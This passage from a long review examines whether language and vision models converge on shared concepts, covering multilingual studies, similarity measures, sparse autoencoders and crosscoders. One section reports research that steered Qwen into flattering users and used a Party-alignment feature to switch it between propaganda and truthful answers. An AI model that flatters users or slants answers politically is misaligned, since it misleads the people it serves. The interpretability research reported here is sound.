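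Researchers disagree about whether the shared part is neutral or is really English. If models translate everything into English, the sharing reflects English dominating their training text and is little evidence that different languages lead to the same concepts. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) reports that Chris Wendler and colleagues found in 2024 that the intermediate states of Llama-2, a model from Meta, move closer to English before the later ones move towards the language of the input. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that Korean and Chinese inputs closely resemble English ones even in a model's early layers, and interprets this as translation into English.

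But a high similarity score between Korean and English sentences doesn't show whether the model is turning Korean into English or turning both into something else. Training a model without English is a better test. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a shared space in the middle layers also appears in models trained on balanced data, and in models trained without English, for example on French, German, Arabic and Chinese. A shared space therefore doesn't require English, although it may still be closer to English in a model trained mostly on English text.

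A single model can form similar concepts in two languages without storing them in the same place. Doshi and colleagues trained networks on two of their invented languages at once. When no sentences mixed the languages, the vectors were arranged similarly in both, but a simple classifier trained to read a hidden symbol from one language did poorly on the other. The amount of text needed for the classifier to work on both languages was inversely proportional to the share of mixed text. The directions for "small" that languages share in a real model may therefore be due in good part to web pages that mix languages.

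### Can a second language change the concepts of the first?

Since languages share space inside a model, learning one might alter concepts in another. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with 40 models of 310 million parameters. Some learned only English, and others also learned Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. They aligned each pair of models by fitting a rotation on 3,000 common English words. They then placed 1,000 other English concepts, many about customs, religion, food and family, along 50 contrasts such as individual and collective. A wedding dress might lie closer to red in one model and closer to white in another.

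The bilingual models differed from the English-only models more than English-only models with different random starting weights differed from each other. This held whether the researchers matched the amount of English or the total amount of training, and whether or not the models were trained on the same English documents. The same concept could move in opposite directions depending on the second language.

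These shifts look more like changes in association than new concepts. The concepts moved along the contrasts, but their 25 nearest neighbours hardly changed. With the same English documents, disagreement about neighbours was only 0.015 higher than for English-only models. The experiment also had only one bilingual model for each language and training condition, so chance may have affected the results for individual languages. Still, it shows that two models can match closely on common words but differ on concepts left out of the fitting.

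If a multilingual model answers the same question differently in two languages, the difference is hard to interpret. The model may have learned different facts from its training data in each language, its replies may follow different customs, or it may be less competent in one of the languages. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* links errors outside English to words that reach the model in fragments, which send too weak a signal to the middle layers. A changed answer is good evidence of different concepts only if the model has learned the relevant facts and processes the words equally well in both languages. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test whether the shifts they found affect the models' output.

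### What else could make separate models alike?

English text in supposedly monolingual training data is the most obvious confound. Zhou and colleagues ran a language-identification program on 5,000 lines from each Goldfish corpus. It found no English lines in the Chinese sample and at most 0.1 per cent in the samples from the other main languages. In 1,000 megabytes of text, 0.1 per cent is about 1 megabyte, less than the 5 megabytes used to train the smallest Goldfish models. English lines therefore can't explain much of the similarity. But the audit didn't cover the five larger models, and checking whole lines can miss an English phrase inside a Chinese sentence.

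Translated text is harder to rule out. A Chinese article translated from English passes the audit but preserves distinctions that an English writer chose to make. The test sentences in FLORES, one of the sets that Zhou and colleagues used, also began as English text, so they seldom call for a Chinese concept without an English equivalent. Lists of concepts can be biased in the same way, by leaving out concepts that the languages don't share. *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) uses 4,397 concepts that appear in lexical databases for all seven of its languages, and adding more languages would have left too few.

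Loanwords may matter too. Separate models have separate vocabularies, so a borrowed word doesn't automatically get the same vector in both, but it may appear in similar contexts in both languages. On one of Zhou and colleagues' test sets, Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters and words, scored 0.67 for single words, while English and Chinese scored 0.34. Part of the difference is probably an artefact, because the shuffled score for Chinese and Japanese was also unusually high, at 0.16.

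Models trained on different languages may also look similar because their training texts cover the same subjects. Søgaard and colleagues found that translation without a dictionary works much worse when the two sets of word vectors come from different kinds of text, such as encyclopaedia articles and medical documents. Shared subject matter doesn't count against Wentworth's hypothesis, which requires systems to deal with mostly the same environment. But it limits what we can conclude about language from a high score. If two English models trained on different topics differ as much as an English and a Chinese model trained on the same topics, then the shared topics account for most of the similarity between the English and Chinese models.

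### A cleaner test

No large-scale test has removed all these confounds. The largest models in Zhou and colleagues' comparison have about 1.5 billion parameters, because most larger models described as monolingual were also trained on measurable amounts of text in other languages. Removing all the confounds would require training new models, but most of the test's design could come from existing experiments.

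The models should be trained on text originally written in English or Chinese, with translations and passages in other languages removed. Researchers would divide each language's text into two groups by topic and train several models on each group, from different random starting weights. Comparing English and Chinese models trained on the same topics would show the effect of language, and comparing English models trained on different topics would show the effect of subject matter. Comparing two English models trained on different documents about the same topics would give a realistic maximum score, which Zhou and colleagues' results for single words lack.

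The test sentences shouldn't be translations either. Native speakers of each language could independently describe the same photographs and short silent films. The photographs and films would include things that the two languages categorize differently, such as rice, brothers and the containers called *píng*. Films of adults looking after their parents would cover at least part of *xiào*. Following Mukherjee and colleagues, the researchers would fit the map between two models on common words and test it on held-out concepts. They would then transplant vectors for those concepts from one model into the other to see whether the receiving model makes the right distinctions.

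The unique abstraction hypothesis predicts that English and Chinese models will match as well as two English models do, even on rice and *xiào*. If the models draw on a limited stock of concepts, one model should lack some of the other's concepts but learn them quickly, as Wentworth's islanders would learn snow. If the models resemble each other only on familiar material, they should fail to match on the held-back concepts and learn the missing ones slowly.

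## Do models trained on text and on images converge?

Similarity between a language model and a model trained only on photographs would be more surprising than similarity between English and Chinese language models, which both learn from text written by people with the same kinds of eyes and brains. It would also bear on Wentworth's dispute with Harwood about the senses. Wentworth expects systems with very different senses to form the same concepts, but only once they are capable enough. If he is right, image and text models should grow more alike as they improve.

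### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different training goals, data and media are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. In the hypothesis, photographs and captions are like two sets of shadows, and models that learn enough from either should recover the same world behind them.

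Huh and colleagues worked out what the shared model would be in an idealised case. Some networks learn by distinguishing pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. With enough data, the dot product of such a network's vectors for a and b approaches, up to a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. Suppose cars appear in 10 per cent of scenes, roads in 20 per cent and both in 8 per cent. Chance alone would put them together in 2 per cent of scenes, so the ratio is 4 and the dot product is fairly large. If every event in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one description, pictures of cars and roads coincide just as often as descriptions of them do. An image network and a text network would then approach the same dot products, and so the same distances between all inputs.

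Real pictures and captions don't meet this condition, because a caption can't fully convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse and a picture can't convey a belief in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues therefore suggest that the information shared by two models' inputs limits how similar the models can become. The hypothesis is then that similarity rises towards this limit as models improve.

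Huh and colleagues give a small example using colours. They counted which colours occur close together in small photographs, and separately took language models' vectors for 20 colour words. Both methods arranged the colours roughly as people do when judging similarity. The language models had learned from text alone, although people who can see colours wrote it.

### The original experiment

The main experiment used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Huh and colleagues gave the pictures to several kinds of vision model, including DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions. They gave the captions to language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families and averaged each model's vectors over the words of the caption. For each pair of models, they calculated neighbour overlap with k = 10 for every combination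 of layers and kept the highest score.

Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also overlapped more with the language models. CLIP had the highest scores, as expected, because its training data included captions. DINOv2 is a fairer test because it was trained without them. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that performed well on more of 19 tasks were more similar to one another.

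The trend is clear, but the scores are low. The highest was about 0.16, meaning that a picture and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

The result also depended on the method. They found no strong signal when they used the vector for the last word of the caption instead of the average. CKA showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same medium. They preferred neighbour overlap partly because they doubted that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, matters much. This is reasonable, but the idealised hypothesis covers those similarities too.

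### Who is near whom

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment on all 204 pairs of 12 language models and 17 vision models, and calibrated the scores against random pairings of pictures and captions. They then correlated each score with the language model's capability. This correlation measures how consistently a score rises with capability, not how much.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
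|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Corrected CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes, on 48 of the pairs | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They concluded that there is little evidence that networks converge on the overall arrangement of inputs. They instead proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on which inputs are near each other. For example, two models might both place a photograph of a robin near photographs of sparrows and finches, even if one packs them together more tightly than the other. The agreement did not extend to distances, even short ones. A version of CKA that gives weight mainly to nearby inputs showed no alignment after calibration.

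Gröger and colleagues present their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, since agreement on neighbours is weaker than agreement on all distances. They found the same contrast between CKA and neighbour overlap for all five kinds of vision model, and again when they compared language models with video models. However, overlap rose with language-model capability for only the two largest of the four video models.

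Shi and colleagues dispute the conclusion about CKA because calibrating the highest score over all pairs of layers can itself remove a trend. To check how often this happens, they measured how CKA with vision models changes with size in four families of language models. The figures are correlations between a language model's size and its highest CKA, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
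|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend vanished, shrank or reversed in the three families where the chance level rose at least as fast as the raw score. It persisted in Pythia, where the raw score rose almost four times as fast as the calibration threshold. Shi and colleagues had predicted a loss in Pythia too, but the pattern still fits their explanation. When they fixed the layers in advance, the trend in CKA kept its direction after calibration in all four families. They conclude that whether models converge on the overall arrangement remains an open question.

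Shi and colleagues' explanation doesn't obviously cover the corrected CKA, however. This score already allows for chance, so calibration should barely affect it, and in their four model families calibration changed the trend by at most 0.06. Yet Gröger and colleagues report that calibration reduced the trend from 0.65 to −0.01. They pooled all their language models, while Shi and colleagues compared models within a family, but it is hard to see why pooling would make calibration remove the trend.

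The trend in neighbour overlap is more robust, since both teams found that calibration hardly changes it. But like the trend in CKA, it can depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. When Shi and colleagues left out the step that limits extreme values, the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models fell from 0.84 to −0.92.

### A car and its caption

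Neighbour overlap can also hide a disagreement, as we can see by extending Koepke and colleagues' example of a car. Suppose a collection contains 25 photographs of cars, one for each combination of five makes and five camera angles, among many pictures of other things. Each caption gives the make and the angle. The vision model groups the cars most closely by angle, while the language model groups their captions most closely by make.

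With k = 4, the nearest neighbours of the front view of a Volkswagen in the vision model are the front views of the four other makes. In the language model, they are the four other views of the Volkswagen, so the overlap is 0. With k = 24, both sets contain all 24 other views, so the overlap is 1.

Suppose only five cars are left, no two of the same make or shown from the same angle. With k = 4, each car's nearest neighbors in both models are the other four cars. The overlap is again 1 because both models group the cars together, even though they arrange them differently within the group.

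Comparing models by ten neighbours among 1,024 Wikipedia pictures may therefore test little more than whether they agree on broad categories. Koepke and colleagues kept these 1,024 items as queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections, the largest with 15 million pictures and captions from the web. The table gives the overlap between the neighbours found with DINOv2 and with OpenLLaMA.

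| Neighbours compared | Among 1,024 items | Among 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Any two models will agree less often on the nearest neighbour when there are millions of candidates, so these figures need a comparison within one medium. As the collection grew, the overlap for the single nearest neighbour stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. The models in each pair are closely related, but overlap was also much more stable between DINOv2 and CLIP's image model, which have quite different training methods, than between pictures and text. Overlap between media fell about fiftyfold, compared with at most a halving within a medium.

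The fall persisted when Koepke and colleagues reselected the layers for each collection, used larger models or models from other families, and replaced a million captions with descriptions of about 500 words. Most of the matches left in the largest collections were near-duplicate pictures that their filters had missed. Overlap between media stayed stable only when they kept the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of the collection. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with models of video and sound.

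Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to the finer scale of the comparison, since smaller disagreements can change the nearest neighbours in a larger collection.

They tested this on sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs. With k = 10, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the sets grew, or by about a third with each doubling. Each doubling reduced the overlap between two vision models by about 14 per cent, and between language models that differed only in their random starting weights by less than 1 per cent. If two models were unrelated, each doubling would halve their overlap.

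The change of scale can't fully explain the drop, because agreement between models of the same medium fell much less under the same change. So image and text models do agree less about fine distinctions. Koepke and colleagues themselves described their test as progressively finer, so the two papers differ mostly in emphasis on this point.

Another test by Koepke and colleagues shows a flaw in neighbour overlap as a measure. A caption can fit many pictures, so they added up to 12 generated pictures for each caption. Neighbour overlap with k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, but CKA and RSA barely changed. In the vision model, a picture's nearest neighbours were now other pictures for the same caption, while in the language model, a caption's neighbours could only be different captions. A low overlap can therefore reflect the number of pictures per caption rather than a difference between the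 models.

### Missing detail or a different arrangement?

A short caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so a language model may fail to match a vision model simply because it lacks the information. Huh and colleagues had found that longer captions increased neighbour overlap. To test how far this effect extends, Koepke and colleagues had a Gemini model describe photographs from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, at lengths from one sentence to more than 1,000 words.

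Longer descriptions helped, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. Language models reading the same descriptions agreed closely with one another at every length, and so did vision models looking at the same photographs. Koepke and colleagues used the agreement among vision models as a ceiling for the agreement between media. After calibration, the results were:

| Comparison between image and text models | Share of the ceiling |
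|---|---|
| CKA, all photographs | 83–92% |
| RSA, all photographs | 51–58% |
| RSA, within each class | 77–85% |
| RSA, between class averages | about 84% |

(The last figure compares a score of 0.79 between media with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models.)

CKA comes much closer to the ceiling than RSA because it depends mostly on the few directions along which the vectors vary most. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the top three directions in DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, RSA was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. CKA hardly changed, because those three directions account for 80 per cent of its weight. The other directions are not just noise, since two vision models, or two language models, agreed almost as well with all directions included as with a few.

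Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two media share coarse categories but organise the details differently. The table supports the claim about details better than it supports a sharp difference between comparisons across categories and comparisons within them, because the models agree about as well, relative to the ceiling, on the photographs within a class as on the class averages. The lowest figure is for all photographs together, where only about one pair in a thousand joins two photographs of the same class. That score therefore depends almost entirely on comparisons such as whether a particular beagle is further from a particular teapot than from a particular truck. Averaging the photographs in each class removes much of the disagreement, so a good part of the gap in RSA concerns distances between unrelated things, which Huh and colleagues thought might not matter.

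Vision and language models nevertheless differ in how they order the distances between inputs, not just in how they space them. Shi and colleagues tested whether a single increasing curve could convert a vision model's distances into a language model's, which would be possible if both models ranked all pairs of inputs in the same order. After they fitted a straight line, allowing any increasing curve typically explained only another 0.04 to 0.12 per cent of the discrepancy. This rules out the mildest reading of the Aristotelian result, that the models arrange inputs in the same way and only stretch the arrangement differently.

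Longer captions also raise the measured similarity between vision and language models. On the same 1,024 pictures, lengthening the descriptions raised their RSA from 0.48 to 0.64 and their CKA from 0.66 to 0.82. Wikipedia captions are often so terse that even language models from different families agreed less about them (RSA of 0.75) than about the longer descriptions (at least 0.92). Gröger and colleagues used the original captions, so their scores probably understate how similar the models can be.

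### Do better language models still move closer?

Current models could be far apart and still be converging, so Koepke and colleagues checked whether the original trend continued in newer language models. They fitted a straight line relating benchmark scores to neighbour overlap with DINOv2 in 19 older models, most of them from the original study. They then used the line to predict the overlap of 36 more recent models, the newest from 2025.

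The table shows how well the predictions did. A value of 1 would be perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the recent models' average overlap for each of them. A negative value means the line did worse than that.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Fit to recent models |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText | predicting text | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | common sense | 0.30 |
| ARC | science questions | −0.58 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | −0.66 |
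| LogiQA2 | logical reasoning | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | arithmetic problems | −1.75 |

On the four benchmarks with negative values, models that outperformed the best older models did not overlap more with DINOv2. Extra training for conversation or reasoning doesn't explain this, because recent models without such training didn't follow the older trend either. When Koepke and colleagues used calibrated RSA or CKA instead of neighbour overlap, the older trend did not continue on any of the six benchmarks.

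This counts against the simple prediction that any gain in capability brings language models closer to vision models. It is weaker evidence that convergence has stopped, because the original claim was mainly about skill at predicting text, and by that measure the trend in neighbour overlap partly continues. A language model can also get much better at arithmetic without learning anything about what photographs show.

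The test also kept the vision models fixed. The plateau appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but Koepke and colleagues left improving the language and vision models together to later work. They used the terse Wikipedia captions, which they had found limit how similar any language model can become to a vision model. We would expect a plateau near that limit even if the models were still converging on everything the captions describe. Repeating the test with long descriptions and newer vision models would test Wentworth's prediction much better.

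### Where the studies disagree

The three papers from 2026 agree on a good deal, and their disagreements are narrower. Image and text models are more alike than chance would predict, and their overlap on the nearest 1 per cent of a collection remains after calibration. Current models are far from matching on all distances in any of the papers.

| Question | Gröger and colleagues | Koepke and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
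|---|---|---|---|
| What do ten shared neighbours among 1,024 items measure? | Local structure | Coarse categories | Agreement at one particular scale |
| Does CKA rise as language models improve? | Largely not, after calibration | Weakly in older models, with no further rise in recent ones | Its trend survives calibration if the layers are fixed in advance |
| Are models converging on the overall arrangement? | Little evidence that they are | No evidence of full convergence | Still open |

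The dispute over "local" is mostly about definition. Ten neighbours are local compared with a score that uses all pairs of inputs, but coarse compared with the nearest ten items among 15 million. Gröger and colleagues still found their trend even with 100 neighbours, about a tenth of the collection. Their hypothesis is that models converge on neighbourhoods, but it doesn't specify how small those neighbourhoods are. If it covers neighbourhoods of any size, the results from large collections count against it. Koepke and colleagues' data support a version limited to the nearest 1 per cent or more, at least for the older language models.

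The dispute over CKA is real because it concerns the same kinds of models and the same pictures. Shi and colleagues have shown that the calibration method could make the trend disappear, but they haven't shown that the models are converging. The four model families they studied are also older than most of Koepke and colleagues' recent models, so a trend in those families doesn't rule out a plateau in newer ones.

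### Resemblance to each other and to the world

The Platonic hypothesis claims that models are becoming more alike and that they are approaching a model of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts a version of the first claim but finds the second unmotivated. In Huh and colleagues' formal account, reality is a series of events with certain probabilities. The paper objects that a probability distribution isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. This objection seems hasty for the idealised case, where the models' dot products do approach a definite quantity, which is how often things occur together. Outside that case, it is much less clear what the models would be converging to.

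*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a different problem, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose something in an animal's brain becomes active when the animal sees a horse or a cow on a dark night. It might represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or correctly represent "horse or cow on a dark night". Correlations between brain activity and animals can't show which is true. Similarity scores also rest on correlations, so they can't show what two models' vectors are about. Two models might group the same Wikipedia pictures because both represent the objects, or because both represent the subjects of the articles. Like grue and green, these explanations differ only on cases outside the test set. The paper recommends studying how models use their representations in tasks.

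Huh and colleagues report that in 2022 Jack Merullo and colleagues connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear map, and the combined system could caption pictures and answer questions about them. The language model could therefore use information from the vision model after only a simple translation. But a system can write many good captions by recognising categories, so this success is weaker evidence about finer distinctions.

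Low overlap at a fine scale doesn't prove that the models have different concepts either. Suppose both models store a car's angle and its age as two numbers, but the vision model multiplies the angle by ten and the language model multiplies the age by ten. The vision model's nearest neighbours will then mostly be cars seen from similar angles, and the language model's will be cars of similar age, so the two lists may have almost nothing in common. Yet dividing the vision model's number for angle by ten and multiplying its number for age by ten gives exactly the language model's representation.

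The unique abstraction hypothesis could still be true despite the large-collection results if image and text models differ only in such weights. It would be harder to defend if the vision model had no concept of a car's age, or if each model mixed angle and age into different combined properties. Neighbour overlap, RSA and CKA can all be low in any of these cases, so telling the cases apart requires comparing the individual concepts.

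## Do individual concepts match from one model to another?

As the gear example showed, two networks can get a perfect similarity score while dividing the same information into different concepts. Rare concepts also barely affect these scores. Suppose an English and a Chinese model share 20 independent features, each active on half of the test sentences. The Chinese model has one more feature, for filial piety, which is just as strong when active but is active on only one sentence in a thousand. The models' linear CKA would be 0.9999996. Researchers have to match features one at a time to find such a difference.

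### Matching neurons

Neurons are the simplest candidates for single features. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers on the same photographs, starting from different random weights. All four reached nearly the same accuracy. The researchers recorded how strongly each neuron responded to a large set of photographs, then paired it with the neuron in another network whose responses correlated most with its own. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated almost perfectly, while the worst correlated at about 0.3. The networks shared a core of features, but each had some that the others lacked.

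A neuron with no close match in another network doesn't necessarily represent anything new. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six neurons to represent human faces where another uses five. One-to-one matching would then pair the sixth neuron with an unrelated one, although both networks can represent the same range of faces. They found that small groups of neurons often covered the same set of directions in different networks even when the individual neurons didn't match.

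Another drawback of treating neurons as concepts is that many of them respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites each of the first network's vectors as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For a sentence about a bowl of rice, these might include a feature for food and another for grain. If h is the original vector, the autoencoder computes

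z = σ(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂,

where z lists how active each feature is, ĥ is the reconstruction of h, and σ sets most entries of z to zero and keeps the rest positive. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α S(z),

where S(z) is a penalty on activity, often the sum of the entries of z, and α sets its weight. A common variant called TopK keeps only the k largest entries and can do without the penalty.

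If a network has one true set of features and sparse autoencoders find it, the result shouldn't depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained nine autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on the same text in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

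They then paired the features of two autoencoders one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Each feature has two vectors, one for detecting it and one for writing it back. A pair counted as shared only if both kinds of vector gave the same pairing and both had a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees). By this standard, two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30 per cent. Even across all nine Pythia autoencoders, about 35 per cent of features appeared in only one.

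Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its partner in the other autoencoder pointed in an almost unrelated direction. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up a network's vectors, not a complete list of the features the network uses.

### Unstable tool or non-unique concepts?

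All nine autoencoders were trained on the same network, so their disagreement can't come from differences between models' concepts. If researchers trained separate autoencoders on an English and a Chinese model and matched 42 per cent of the features, they would have found no more disagreement than between two autoencoders trained on one model.

Much of the instability comes from the tool's settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after training on a billion tokens (words or word fragments), about 64 per cent of features were stable across starting weights when 64 could be active at once, 56 per cent when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could. The network's own concepts can't depend on how many features an autoencoder may use at once. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with longer training, with smaller dictionaries, and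 with a penalty on activity instead of TopK.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined which features fail to reappear. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other autoencoders. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but these autoencoders had fewer features, and the test compared only the vectors used to reconstruct the layer's activations from the features. Most features reappeared either in nearly all the autoencoders or in almost none.

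The stable features are better candidates for concepts than the unstable ones. Removing stable features badly damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions. Removing unstable features did little harm, although four times as many were removed to allow for their being active less often. Stable features also more often captured phrases and broader meanings, while unstable ones tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation.

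Although the unstable features didn't reappear individually, together they covered roughly the same set of directions in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that different runs often choose different axes for the same region, as one could when describing the gear's speed and temperature.

Sparsity can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. Suppose a model represents obedience and gratitude as perpendicular directions of length 1, so that a sentence about obedience alone gives the vector (1, 0) and one about gratitude alone gives (0, 1). A dictionary with a separate feature for each concept needs only one active feature per sentence, whereas a mixed feature would always need a second one to correct it. But if every sentence expresses both concepts equally, giving (1, 1), one mixed feature with an activity of 1.41 is enough, while two separate features would both have to be active, with a total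 activity of 2.

This favours separate features for things that often occur separately, which gives a reason for concepts to be discrete that the natural latent theorem doesn't provide. But it also makes the features depend on the data. An autoencoder trained on text where obedience and gratitude towards parents nearly always appear together might find a single feature close to *xiào*, even if the network could tell them apart. When the proportions of the two vary, a dictionary with one combined feature and a dictionary with two separate features can have nearly the same loss, and which one the autoencoder learns may depend on its starting weights.

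So the instability comes partly from the tool and partly from some regions having no preferred axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reduced the part caused by the tool by pooling features from many runs, keeping those most likely to reappear, and building new autoencoders from them. These reconstructed the vectors about as well as ordinary ones. But a clear meaning isn't enough to show that a feature is real. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues, who got plausible explanations for features even from language models with random, untrained weights.

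### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids matching two separate dictionaries by fitting a single one to both models. Lindsey's team at Anthropic introduced the method in 2024. Both models read the same text, giving vectors x_A and x_B at each point. The crosscoder combines these into one list of active features, z, and reconstructs both vectors from it. In its basic form, training minimises

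‖x_A − D_A z‖² + ‖x_B − D_B z‖²,

while allowing only a few active features at a time. Each feature has one direction in model A, a column of D_A, and another in model B. If the first is much longer than the second, the feature belongs mainly to A.

This objective favours shared features. A feature that reduces each model's error by one unit lowers the total by two, while a feature useful to one model lowers it by only one. With few features active at a time, the crosscoder tends to overlook what only one model has. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. If z_A, z_B and z_S are the activities of A's own features, B's own features and the shared ones, the objective becomes

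‖x_A − D_A(z_A, z_S)‖² + ‖x_B − D_B(z_B, z_S)‖² + αR,

where R is an extra term that revives features that have stopped being active. A's own features can't help reconstruct B, so nothing pushes them to become shared.

They used this to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the American company Meta, with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5 per cent reserved for each model. Because the models split text differently, the researchers first aligned the pieces. For example, if one model kept "1989" whole and the other split it into "198" and "9", they compared the vectors at the end of the number.

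The dictionary's shared features could be used to transfer a behaviour from one model to the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken started with a direction that causes Llama to flatter the user, which they had found without the crosscoder. They picked the ten shared features closest to it in Llama and averaged the corresponding directions in Qwen. Adding this average to Qwen's vectors caused Qwen to flatter the user in a very similar way. This is good evidence of a shared feature space, because the two models were built separately and the crosscoder had no feature for flattery that closely matched the original direction.

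### Features that only one model has

Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party among Qwen's reserved features. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When they strengthened the feature, Qwen produced something like propaganda, and when they weakened it, Qwen answered more truthfully. Qwen also had narrower features for official positions on Taiwan and Hong Kong. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority.

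A second comparison set OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B against a DeepSeek model. The OpenAI model had its own feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, which the researchers had not expected. The DeepSeek model had another feature for alignment with the Party, but this isn't an independent replication because the model was built on Qwen3-8B.

The researchers claim that Qwen has a direction for Communist Party alignment with no simple counterpart in Llama, and that this direction affects what Qwen writes. They stress that this does not show that Llama lacks the concept. A person can understand a party's position without defending it. The feature looks more like a disposition Qwen acquired in training than a different way of categorizing things, so it is weak evidence that the models' concepts of rice or brothers differ.

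The method can also identify differences that don't exist. It reserves 6,554 features for each model however similar the two models are, so that number doesn't measure how much they differ. In tests on artificial data with known concepts, reserving features helped the crosscoder find more of the concepts that were truly exclusive to one model, but generally also made it label more shared concepts as exclusive. In the real models, most of the features it labelled exclusive didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied across five training runs. The broad Party feature appeared in all five, American exceptionalism in four, and the narrower Chinese political features in only two or three.

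To check a feature, the researchers translated its direction into the other model with a separately trained linear map. They then strengthened the feature in both models, and another AI model rated how similar the effects were. All the political features got the highest exclusivity score, but so did a Llama feature that makes the model talk about floating islands. Its translated version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user" instead. Qwen presumably has a concept of islands, so the map more likely failed to find the right direction. A top score therefore doesn't rule out a counterpart in the other model.

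An ordinary crosscoder is likely to miss real differences between models, and adding reserved features is likely to produce false ones. As with similarity scores, a fair comparison of an English and a Chinese model would need a baseline from two English models, which might have just as many exclusive features.

### Translating without examples

Another approach is to translate between two models' vectors without giving the translator any matched pairs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for text embeddings, which represent a whole passage as one vector. Its method, vec2vec, extends the earlier work on translating words without a dictionary.

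The method maps both models' vectors into a common space and from there into either model's own space. Training pushes the translated vectors, as a group, to be indistinguishable from the target model's real ones. It also requires that a vector translated to the other model and back returns to where it started, and that translation preserves the similarities between passages. The two models' training vectors came from non-overlapping sets of a million passages each.

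The researchers tested the translator by checking whether each translated vector was closer to the target model's vector for the same passage than to its vector for any other passage. The table leaves out pairs among the three models that started from the same base network, because those models were almost perfectly compatible without translation. Each range shows how the results varied across pairs of models.

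| Test | Candidates | Correct passage ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| To or from CLIP, which learned partly from images | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The first row is striking because guessing would succeed about once in 8,000 tries, and using the vectors untranslated was no better. The cosine similarities, which reach 0.92, are much less informative. For one pair of models, vec2vec and a simpler method reached similar cosines, 0.87 and 0.85, but vec2vec ranked the right passage first 95 per cent of the time, while the simpler method almost never did.

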